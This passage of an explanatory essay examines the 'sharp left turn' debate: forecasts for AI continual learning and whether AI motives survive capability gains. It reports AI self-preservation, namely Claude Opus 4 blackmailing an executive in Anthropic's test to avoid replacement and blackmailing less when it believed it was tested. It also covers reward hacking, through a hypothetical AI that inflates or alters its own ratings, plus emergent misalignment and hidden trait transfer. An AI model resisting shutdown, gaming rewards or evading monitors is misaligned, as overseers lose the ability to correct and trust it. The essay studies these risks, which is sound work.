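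Any of these results would be evidence that the transition has begun only if the developers supplied nothing but electricity and computers during the experiment. The gains would also have to continue past the first few rounds, because an agent can improve quickly while it learns the format of a task and then stop improving.

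## How soon and how abruptly it could arrive

A forecast about the sharp left turn can be about when it happens, how long the transition takes, or how fast the finished system learns. These can vary independently. A small team might not find the right method until 2045, then complete the transition in a month. Or a company might release a weak form of the ability in 2027 and the full version 15 years later. In either case, the finished system could learn faster or more slowly than people.

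In *Foom & Doom 1*, written in June 2025, Byrnes (2025) expected the kind of AI that will make the transition to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". He thinks this AI will then take roughly zero to two years to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, meaning that it figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Such a system might read about cryptocurrency for a day and then understand it better than any human expert.

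The span of zero to two years covers more than the sharp left turn, since it starts with an obscure research project and ends well beyond human ability. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes had guessed that the transition itself would take perhaps a couple of years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expected it to take much longer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that AI companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and might need another 5 to 10 years to match humans at it.

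### Human history as evidence about speed

Byrnes's main evidence is that human brains have changed little in 100,000 years while human knowledge has grown enormously. A learner with generation, selection and accumulation can therefore learn a great deal without anyone redesigning it.

The same history is weaker evidence that this happens quickly. People with modern brains spent nearly nine-tenths of those 100,000 years without farming, which began only about 12,000 years ago, so the change was sudden only by the standards of evolution. Byrnes expects AI to learn far faster than people. He thinks training could take a system from random weights to adult human ability in about two weeks, roughly 500 times as fast as a person who takes 20 years. At that rate, 100,000 years of human progress would still take an AI 200 years, though it would presumably need much less because it could start from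 what people already know.

Pope thinks human history is not evidence about how fast AI will advance. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture, which let people keep some of the learning that other animals lose when they die, a gain that could happen only once.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computation into one large training run. Each new model starts from scratch, so the computation used to train earlier models is lost, but each also uses far more than its predecessor. If every model uses ten times as much computation as the last, recovering the computation from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to what the newest one uses. If the factor were three, it would add 50%. Pope puts the equivalent waste in evolution at a factor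 of about a billion.

He also points to experiments that copied evolution's two levels, with an outer process that shapes learners and an inner process in which they learn. One method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

Pope accounts for training but not for what happens after release. A deployed model works on an enormous number of problems, and whatever it learns in one conversation is normally lost when the conversation ends. This is more like the loss of an animal's learning when it dies than he allows. It is hard to say how much a company would gain by keeping what the model learns, because a model with fixed weights may not learn much from each problem.

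Byrnes answers that passing on ideas is only part of the first ingredient, and that human progress also needed selection and accumulation. Many young birds and mammals learn from their parents, yet no other species has built up knowledge as people have, so learning from the previous generation can't be enough on its own. Pope could reply that these animals pass on too little, since he says the jump came when learners could pass on "non-trivial amounts of knowledge".

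Byrnes also denies that the human jump was just a one-time change from no science to some science. He is confident that the next 100,000 years would bring even bigger surprises than the last 100,000. This is a good reason to expect open-ended learning to continue once it exists, but it is little evidence of how abruptly it would start, since a process that never stops can still begin slowly.

Even if Pope is right, he has only removed an argument for a sudden change. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that he claims only that history supports neither side. Predicting the length of the transition requires looking at how AI might acquire the missing ability.

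### A new algorithm, a new training setup or more scale

Researchers might invent a learning algorithm quite unlike the ones behind language models. Byrnes expects this in *Foom & Doom 1* and cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to fit in the rather small human genome, so he expects its core to be fairly simple. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories conflict, and the simulations based on them are rudimentary. Sutton also wants a different design, and he told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. A new algorithm could make the transition very abrupt, because the decisive step might be one training run. The date is also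 very hard to predict, because it depends on when someone discovers the algorithm.

Developers could instead keep the language model and change how they train it. According to a reader's comment on Patel's essay, this happens in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future. In the scenario, companies find ways to update their models every month, then every week, and discover a more humanlike method only after AI has sped up their research. The reader also imagines AI agents running the whole process by identifying which missing skill is holding them back, building practice tasks for it and retraining the shared model.

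Such a system could learn inefficiently and still learn fast. If it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to pick up a skill, 10,000 copies gathering experience together would still learn it ten times as fast as one person. This wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. The transition would probably look gradual from outside, as the gaps between updates became shorter and people did less of the work.

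Scaling alone might also be enough. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks that if developers keep scaling, they will get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Recent history gives this view some support. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says AI agents went from unreliable to widely useful around December 2025, although he could see no progress on continual learning. He attributes the change to more data and computation, which made the models less likely to fail at any given step.

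Steady improvement in how reliably a model performs each step of a task can produce a sudden gain in usefulness. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see a leap, even if the error rate per step had been falling smoothly for years.

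But the agents succeeded with fixed weights, which shows that companies could go further without continual learning than many people had expected, not that scaling produces it. Patel adds that AI companies are paying for training tasks that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such things on the job. He also cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to provide a gain comparable to that from a new generation of GPT.

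### The case for an abrupt transition

Byrnes's case in *Foom & Doom 1* depends on the new algorithm needing very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AI with human-level ability, using less than a thousandth of the computation used to train leading language models in 2022. He bases this guess on his view of what the human brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such an AI once the method was known.

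He also expects little further research to be necessary. He estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the new AI's first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models will reach superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

A language model quickly becomes useful by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks human knowledge then limits how capable it can become. The AI he has in mind would work things out for itself from the start, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before it reached human level. He sees no particular reason for its progress to stop there, since developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies of it. Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let such an AI do impressive work but still keep it below superintelligence through hundreds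 of person-years of experiments, and he challenges his critics to name one.

His account also implies very little warning. Until near the end, the new AI would be less useful than existing language models, so few people would pay attention to it, and its developers would have more reason to improve it than to prepare it for customers. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could take it from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. A group with a clear lead could choose to go more slowly, but he thinks this would realistically add only months.

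Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after someone could have invented them, but he offers counterexamples such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. The brain is better evidence because it shows that an efficient general learner is possible, though the first artificial version may be far less efficient.

### The continual-learning overhang

The transition could also be abrupt if it happens in language models. An overhang is a stock of resources that has built up while one necessary piece is missing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* applies the idea to today's models, which already hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes and can read hundreds of pages at once. They lack a way to move knowledge from the context window into the weights. A team that found one would not have to develop the other abilities from scratch.

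Google's researchers have already adapted an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights. They replaced some of its frozen parts with layers that learn at different speeds, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens, about 6% of what Levine and colleagues used to train their 13-billion-weight historical model from scratch. The adapted model then learned a series of new categories with less forgetting than several other methods produced. So developers may be able to add this kind of learning to a finished model with fairly little extra training, at least at this size.

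The Titans method may not work as well at larger sizes, as the biggest model in the experiments had only 760 million weights. Such a system would also be expensive to run. Companies serve many users cheaply by processing their requests together with the same weights, which becomes much harder if each user's copy has changed. The essay predicts that companies will begin with updates that many users can share, or with custom versions for large employers. These costs might delay a public release without delaying the transition, because a company could let one model keep learning for its own use.

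Byrnes expects an AI that is not built on a language model, but it would have overhangs of its own. One is the large number of computer chips already in the world. Another is what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Most of these papers are hard to apply now, but he thinks researchers could quickly use the details once they understood the basic design.

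### The cost of each further gain

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that weaker versions of the new AI would come first. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would train a much less efficient version on a huge cluster and use it to automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or having it imitate human work. A simple core idea wouldn't necessarily make development fast. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took years to develop.

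The commenter also uses AlphaZero's results at Go to question whether AI would move quickly past human level. AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely players' skill varies) for each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above. The commenter estimates that going from one to the other would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. But for AI that is about to match the best humans, the commenter expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain of 5.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

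How quickly the first human-level system could be scaled up depends on how much computing power it uses. Wiblin says the computing power available for AI is tripling every year. If the first system already used everything its developers could get, a 300-fold increase would take about 5 years at that rate, and a 40,000-fold increase nearly 10. Better algorithms would shorten these times. But if the first system ran on one gaming card, a rich company could provide 40,000 times as much computing power almost immediately. Much of the dispute is therefore about how efficient the first working version will be, which nobody can measure until it exists.

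Patel also expects partial methods to arrive first. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thinks one company will make some initial progress, its competitors will work out how by using the product, and all of them will gradually improve on it. He notes that earlier advantages that were supposed to put one company far ahead, such as data from users' chats, did little to reduce competition.

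Byrnes considers a version of this in which AI reaches superintelligence in three or five steps instead of one, and replies that at least one of the steps would still be enormous. This seems plausible if a new algorithm that needs little compute is responsible, but he gives no separate reason to expect it if developers gradually improve language models. He guesses the transition would take a couple of years, which is far shorter than Patel's 5 to 10 years but would still leave time for imperfect systems to appear before the complete one.

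### What 1,000 copies could learn in a month

After the transition, the speed of learning would depend partly on whether copies of a system could share what they learned. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies for a month, and each gains a month of work experience. If the company can merge what they learned, one system gains 1,000 months of experience, or about 83 years, instead of one month.

Byrnes says one advantage AI would have over people is that copies could merge the changes to their weights. Patel describes a different method, suggested by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do different jobs and a central "hive mind" model then trains on what they all learned. Patel expects diminishing returns, though. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

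The middle row below assumes, purely for illustration, that the benefit grows with the square root of the number of copies, so a thousand copies would learn about 32 times as much as one.

| | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Copies can't merge their learning | 1 month each | 1 year each |
| Merged, with much of it overlapping | 2.6 years | 32 years |
| Merged, with no overlap | 83 years | 1,000 years |

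Even with no overlap, 83 years gathered this way would not be equivalent to 83 years in a row. A person can use what she learned in her tenth year throughout her eleventh, but copies that merge once a month can build on each other's discoveries only 12 times a year. This matters little for learning how 1,000 different offices do their accounts, but a great deal in mathematics, where most ideas depend on earlier ones. Also, if one copy reaches a false conclusion and nothing filters it out, the next merge will spread it to all 1,000.

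The need for real-world testing would slow some kinds of learning further. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, notes that clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If a drug took 3 years to discover and 10 to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would only cut the total from 13 years to 10.

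Narayanan expects the economy to adapt slowly too. Factories took 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganize the buildings and the work. Patel, citing Byrnes, replies that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that an AI that could learn like a person would do the same. This is a good answer for office work, where a new employee mostly needs to learn how things are done, but learning quickly doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

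### Forecasts and how they stand in December 2026

Transformer reports predictions about continual learning from Amodei, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Patel gave his first dates for it in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025).

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
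| Patel | June 2025 | A 50% chance by 2032 of AI that learns office work on the job as well as people do | Open |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | A new kind of AI, capable of superintelligence, in 5 to 25 years | Open |
| Amodei | August 2025 | The problem may be "not as difficult as it seems" | No date to check |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Agreed with Patel that the problem is a major bottleneck | Still looks right |
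| Patel | December 2025 | Companies probably release something they call continual learning in 2026; human level may take 5 to 10 more years | First part unclear, second part open |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | "Continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not supported by public evidence |

Two of these forecasts, Douglas's and the first part of Patel's from December 2025, have deadlines at the end of 2026. No public evidence supports Douglas's forecast, since no major company appears to have released a language model that keeps learning while in use, and researchers still present much smaller advances as news. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a way for a system to correct its predictions while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

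Douglas could claim to be partly right if "satisfying" includes good notes and long context windows. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that these would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Anthropic may also have unpublished systems that would support him. Patel's prediction for 2026 is similarly hard to judge because it depends on what companies choose to call continual learning.

Sutskever raised a broader concern than memory on Patel's podcast, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, solving catastrophic forgetting would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a model that remembered everything could still need far more experience than a person to learn the same job.

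Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and said continual learning was one of the missing pieces. He said the estimate was an intuition based on 15 years of watching predictions about AI. thezvi replied that a decade seemed "like an eternity". According to Wiblin, Karpathy also dismissed AI agents as "slop" that October, then said two months later that they were transforming his profession. He had changed his mind about programming tools, not about continual learning, but the reversal is a reason to treat anyone's predicted dates as very uncertain.

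The lack of a breakthrough in 2026 is some evidence against the earliest dates, but much weaker evidence about how abrupt the transition will be. If Patel is right, the coming years should bring a series of products that each learn a little better than the last. Byrnes thinks the public may see almost nothing until shortly before the transition, so a quiet year is about what he would expect whether it is 3 years away or 20.

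## What the transition could do to alignment

However long the transition takes, a system that has gone through it will keep changing after its developers finish training it. They will have tested its motives only in the circumstances that existed at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those motives to fail in later circumstances, which is what they mean by "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Their critics think alignment may well generalize further than capabilities.

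### How learning could undermine good motives

Suppose a company trains an AI to handle complaints and rewards it for high customer ratings. In training, the AI can get a high rating only by solving the customer's problem. It might come to care about solving problems, or only about ratings. Training can't distinguish between these motives, because they lead to the same actions. The AI then goes on learning by itself:

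1. **It discovers new options.** It works out which phrases leave customers grateful even if their problem remains. Later it finds a way to alter the ratings.
2. **Its situation moves away from its training.** The training cases didn't include these options, because nobody had thought of them. The AI's own discoveries have caused a distribution shift.
3. **Facts correct its beliefs.** If it picks the wrong phrases, its ratings fall and it tries others.
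4. **Nothing similar corrects its motives.** If it cares about ratings, the tricks work, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to care about customers instead.

More training of the same kind would not have helped much, because the cases that would distinguish the two motives depend on an option nobody has thought of, and such cases never appear, however long the run. A longer run helps when the distinguishing cases are merely rare. If they were one in 1,000, a run of 10,000 cases would almost certainly contain some.

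Byrnes quotes a passage of *AGI Ruin* in which Yudkowsky says that a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training then corrects, but a motive can pass every test developers set and still be wrong elsewhere. Byrnes explains this using the learning loop. The loop keeps working in new fields, since experiments expose errors in modern biotechnology just as they did in 17th-century physics, but no experiment shows whether an outcome is good.

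Soares compares good reasoning to a well that learners slide into from many directions, because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. These lessons don't determine the learner's goals. Skill in chemistry, for example, can help someone make either medicine or poison. Whatever an AI's goals are, it can usually do little to achieve them once it is off, so it has a reason to abandon a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

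Each adjustment of the weights during training might instead teach the AI a little ability and a little good motivation together. Soares attributes this objection to the researcher Vivek Hebbar, but warns that he may be misrepresenting Hebbar's view. Soares replies that much of a powerful AI's ability will come from outside training, just as much of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. This reply fits open-ended autonomous learning well, because a system can work things out for itself after training without anyone scoring the results. Soares also doubts that a monitoring program could keep track of the system's thoughts, because the system might develop concepts that the program can't interpret.

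This argument is incomplete, because an AI's motives might stay the same rather than get worse even if nothing corrects them. Soares also needs to show that the motives were never quite right, or that something works against them, such as the incentive to avoid shutdown. His main example is human evolution.

### What human evolution shows about motives

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies than their rivals. Biologists measure this success as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies passed on through a person's own children and through relatives she has helped. People like sugar, sex and company, which used to lead to surviving children, but they don't usually aim for fitness itself. They didn't adopt it as their goal even once they could reason about it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

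In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection produced a mixture of drives instead of a single desire for fitness. Part of the answer is that early humans could not have represented that goal, since people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares grants that people love their children but asks whether they care that the children have genomes. Most parents probably wouldn't mind much if their children could live just as well without genomes.

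In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges evolution by its results, giving humans a score of more than 10,000 compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence often broke the link with reproduction, there should be ruins left by clever species that died out because they stopped having children. Nobody has found any, but their absence fits equally well with the possibility that such intelligence is very rare and has arisen on Earth only once.

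A commenter objected that selection favours genes that outcompete their rivals, even if the whole population shrinks. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more children than everyone else, so the gene spreads. But carriers use up shared food, and once everyone has the gene, the shortage cuts births by 30%. A previously stable population then shrinks by 23% per generation, since 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

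Katja Grace (2024) argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* that selection favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity may do astonishingly well at this by spreading to other galaxies, although she also sees a large chance that it will destroy itself. One reader replied that humans unsurprisingly pursue survival, since it helps with almost any goal. An AI would probably pursue its own survival too, but this would reassure its developers only if survival was what they had wanted from it.

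Kaj Sotala's objection is more useful for thinking about AI. He argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits change. Soot from factories favoured dark moths in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones. Selection also favoured people who cared for their children, and most people still care for theirs. Sotala doesn't see contraception as a complete change from earlier behaviour, because people had long limited the size of their families in other ways, including infanticide, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. Byrnes accepts that the old drives remain, but he thinks how people live has still changed enormously.

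Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the aim:

| Possible aim | Have humans kept to it? |
|---|---|
| A conscious desire for fitness | Mostly no, and early humans couldn't have had it |
| The drives that selection favoured | Mostly yes |
| Leaving more copies of one's genes than others do | Often not, especially when people can easily choose to have fewer children |
| A large population | Yes, so far |
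| Lasting existence | Too early to say |

The survival of human drives is encouraging if developers can train exactly the motive they want. But they may only be able to train motives that happen to produce good behaviour at the time, in which case people's use of contraception is a better guide to what to expect. We can't tell from human history which of these developers will manage.

Selection may eventually correct the mismatch. Robin Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that, with enough further evolution, people will come to value having descendants directly. But this would take many generations, as families with that motive gradually replaced those without it. AI developers could correct their mistakes in a similar way only if they were still able to try again after making them.

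### The story of Ev

Evolution has no foresight, which makes it a poor model of an AI developer. Byrnes replaces it with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and innate drives to guide the learning, such as pain from injuries and a liking for sugar that is stronger when they are hungry. She tests groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

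Evolution selected human desires for their effect on reproduction, but in 2025 people want many things that don't serve it. Nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, although donating would spread their genes. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky, and others take Ozempic because they dislike their evolved appetite. Humans evolved a taste for novelty that led them to explore their surroundings, and they now also satisfy it by playing video games indoors.

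Byrnes describes inventions such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl as reward hacking, because they satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment. This doesn't mean that every learner tries to maximise reward, and Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine. In *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022), Alex Turner similarly argues that feedback reshapes how an AI thinks, and that the AI need not seek more of it. Even so, Byrnes thinks that cultures with enough time and technology often drift towards satisfying their drives this directly.

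The story fixes two problems with the evolutionary argument. First, Ev can plan, unlike natural selection, and like an AI developer she designs a learning algorithm and a source of reward but leaves the details to learning. Second, the story avoids the dispute over what natural selection was "for". Ev is fictional, so readers can decide whether she is delighted by the size of the human population or dismayed by low birth rates. Either way, she is surprised, even though she designed the drives and tested the result.

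The story leaves open whether the surprises from AI would be harmful. One reader pointed out that people still avoid pain and injury, even though they now face dangers that didn't exist in Ev's time, such as car accidents. The reader expected "Don't kill humans" to be just as durable in AI, because almost all training would reinforce it. Another reader noted that societies sometimes resist reward hacking, as they did when smoking declined.

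The story also adds no evidence, because it retells the history of the same single species. It shows that a careful designer could be badly surprised, but not how often that would happen. Ev did nothing for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers could keep watching and step in.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, partly because people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Young children can tell when things have gone wrong, even in new situations, but are bad at fixing them. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Human writing also contains a lot of discussion of values, so a language model learns a lot about them with little extra training.

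Millidge finds support in how developers train models. A reward model, which scores answers, is often a small addition to a much larger network, yet it works well enough to guide training. He also thinks caution is easier to achieve than skill, because an AI that is unsure whether people would like an outcome can assume they wouldn't. It has no similar default when it doesn't know how to build a bridge.

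Byrnes illustrates the argument with a "super-plague", which he doesn't know how to make but opposes making. If an AI learned this preference from people, the preference would still apply after the AI discovered how to make a plague that no human could. Pope mainly rejects the evidence from human evolution, as he also does in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

Judging an action is much harder when nobody can work out its consequences than when the outcome is something familiar, like a plague. A person who opposes plagues may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar virus would start one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the problem that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI becomes more capable. It proposes modelling what the person giving feedback believes about the AI's behaviour. If she praised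 a program because she wrongly believed the AI had tested it, for instance, developers could take that into account when interpreting her praise, but only if they knew what she believed.

Caution also limits a system more if it keeps making discoveries, because it constantly meets outcomes that nobody has judged. A system that avoided all of them would be of little use, and its developers would be tempted to make it less cautious. Millidge also concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that a more powerful system could exploit if it directly optimized for high scores.

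Knowing what people value is also different from caring about it. Millidge makes a strong case that AIs will understand human values, but he says he doesn't fully understand how training instils those values. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training's preference for simple solutions helps clever behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour. It also argues that the main obstacle isn't AIs being mistaken about what their supervisors want.

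Both slogans can be true, because an AI's understanding of human preferences could generalize further than its practical skills, while its motivation to act on those preferences could generalize less than either.

### Keeping people in the loop

If people took part in every round of the learning loop, they could react to each discovery before the AI built on it. Byrnes suspects that many optimists are imagining this, because people use language models this way today. But waiting for people would only slow down a system that could run the whole loop by itself.

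Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of such a system around the clock, and each makes ten important decisions an hour. That is 240,000 decisions a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 2,500 reviewers. Spot checks would require fewer reviewers, but they would still have to understand what they were checking. Competition makes oversight harder, because companies whose AIs rarely stop to ask for approval could earn more.

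A reader of the review suggested giving an AI less room to drift between corrections. Byrnes agreed that this would prevent the problem if the AI always had the same abilities and ways of thinking as its supervisors and was corrected continuously, but he doubts that assumption.

He is also sceptical of plans to have AI solve alignment first. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers 50% more productive, but thinks a tenfold gain would require the kind of AI the researchers are trying to make safe. That claim is less certain now than when he wrote it, because frozen models do a growing share of AI research. But people still judge which results matter, and that judgment is especially important in alignment, where an answer can seem right and fail later.

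### Whether good motives would last

An AI could apply its ingenuity only to its assigned task, without rethinking what it wants. An AI working on protein folding, for example, would find new ways to think about proteins and remain as obedient as before. Byrnes asks how developers would ensure this. He cites a 2023 discussion between Soares and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, in which Soares argued that the learning loop requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which would lead it to reconsider its motives.

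Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this and describes the step as neither fine by default nor doomed. Learning also changes some human motives but not others. A mathematician can spend decades improving her methods without questioning her love for her children, but some people lose their religious faith through study. Whether a motive survives may depend largely on how closely it is tied to beliefs that could turn out to be false.

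Byrnes also worries that obedience would not be enough even if it lasted. He thinks some current research on dangerous viruses, often government-funded, risks a catastrophe for little benefit, and an obedient AI would help with it. To try to talk the researchers out of it, an AI would need better judgment than theirs, which it couldn't get just by learning their preferences. Developers would face this serious problem even if their AI's motives never changed, because it concerns what to align an AI with.

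### Doing better than Ev

Evolution did not make humans want genetic fitness for its own sake. AI developers might do better by finding a concept such as human flourishing inside a trained model and making it the model's explicit goal. They can also test a system in simulated environments and inspect its internal activity. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive without correction as the system made many discoveries, and he knows of no precedent for that. He also doesn't expect testing to provide much certainty, because he has observed human behaviour all his life and still can't predict what humanity will become.

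One reader thought Byrnes had underestimated how much more detail language models receive than Ev's humans did. Ev gave her humans a few crude drives, such as those for food and comfort, which only roughly matched her real aim. A language model learns from millions of anecdotes about how people felt, from judges' decisions and from thousands of philosophy books. Developers can also train it on a written specification of how it should behave, and add whatever they find missing before training the next model.

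Another reader contrasted human drives with goals that people understand as concepts. The drives have to rely on simple signals such as sweetness, because the genome has little room for anything more complicated. But educated adults also pursue concepts such as fairness, which apply more easily to new situations. If developers could state an AI's goals as concepts, the goals might last better than Ev's drives did.

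These are good reasons to doubt that AI will repeat human history closely. But good behaviour before the transition can't show whether a detailed specification will still work afterwards. Byrnes expects the AI that makes the transition to be trained differently, which could weaken the influence of human writing. A detailed specification also covers only situations that people have imagined, although its general principles could apply to others.

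Byrnes also mentions an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers give AIs social and moral drives resembling human ones and then accept whatever the AIs come to value after learning and reflection. People already do something similar when they leave the future to the next generation. He doesn't think current training leads to this outcome by default, and the approach would require far more trust in the starting drives than anyone has yet justified.

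### Experiments with new facts, memory and further training

Researchers can't yet test a system that learns without limit, but they can test whether smaller changes affect a model's behaviour. In June 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 handled email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

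Reading the messages didn't change the model's weights, but the new facts changed which actions seemed useful, as a discovery might. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and the experiment doesn't show that the model's values changed. Reassuring test results are still harder to trust after this experiment, because in one version the model resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it said it believed the situation was real, but 6.5% of the time when it said it was probably in a test.

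Memory can also affect alignment. In late 2025, Jiayi Geng and colleagues studied how a model's stated beliefs change as its context grows. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's answers had shifted by 54.7% on their measure. Grok 4's views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts that argued for the opposite position. Some flexibility is desirable, since good arguments should change minds. But the results suggest that developers can't assume a model with months of notes will still hold the views it had when they tested it.

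Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

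The researchers also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model remained well behaved, which suggests that the apparent deception, not the flawed code itself, had caused the earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers later reversed the change with about 120 examples of secure code. This gives both sides some support, because a small amount of training damaged the model's behaviour and an even smaller amount repaired it, though the repair depended on people noticing the damage.

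Developers may not always notice when a model picks up unwanted traits. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Evans, explains that developers often train cheaper models on text from other models, and that unwanted traits can pass between them even after developers remove the obviously bad examples. In the best-known experiment, from July 2025, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy without those instructions on the lists, and the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins.

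Models in a lineage would often train on their predecessors' work, which could pass on an unwanted motive. A Lean check could confirm every proof in the training data without detecting that the proofs carried such a motive. Qureshi describes a possible safeguard called persona vectors. Researchers compare a model's internal activity with and without a trait such as flattery, then use the difference to monitor the trait or to strengthen or weaken it. This gives them some control over behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain how the model represents a complicated idea such as evil.

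Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and newer ones may be more stable. The experiments still show that good behaviour in one situation doesn't guarantee it in another. They can't show whether a model's motives would survive the transition, because people chose the facts, conversations and training examples, and none of the models changed its own situation through years of discoveries. Byrnes compares the problem to a person's values changing over decades. Testing a frozen model is closer to watching that person answer one question.

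Historical models could provide a better test. Developers could train a model on text from before 1931, train it to be honest and considerate, test its behaviour, and then teach it about later inventions such as the contraceptive pill and the internet. They could compare its judgments before and after, and see whether it still behaved well when it had options that didn't exist in its original training text. But people would still be supplying the discoveries and choosing their order, so the model could pass while a system that made its own discoveries might still fail.
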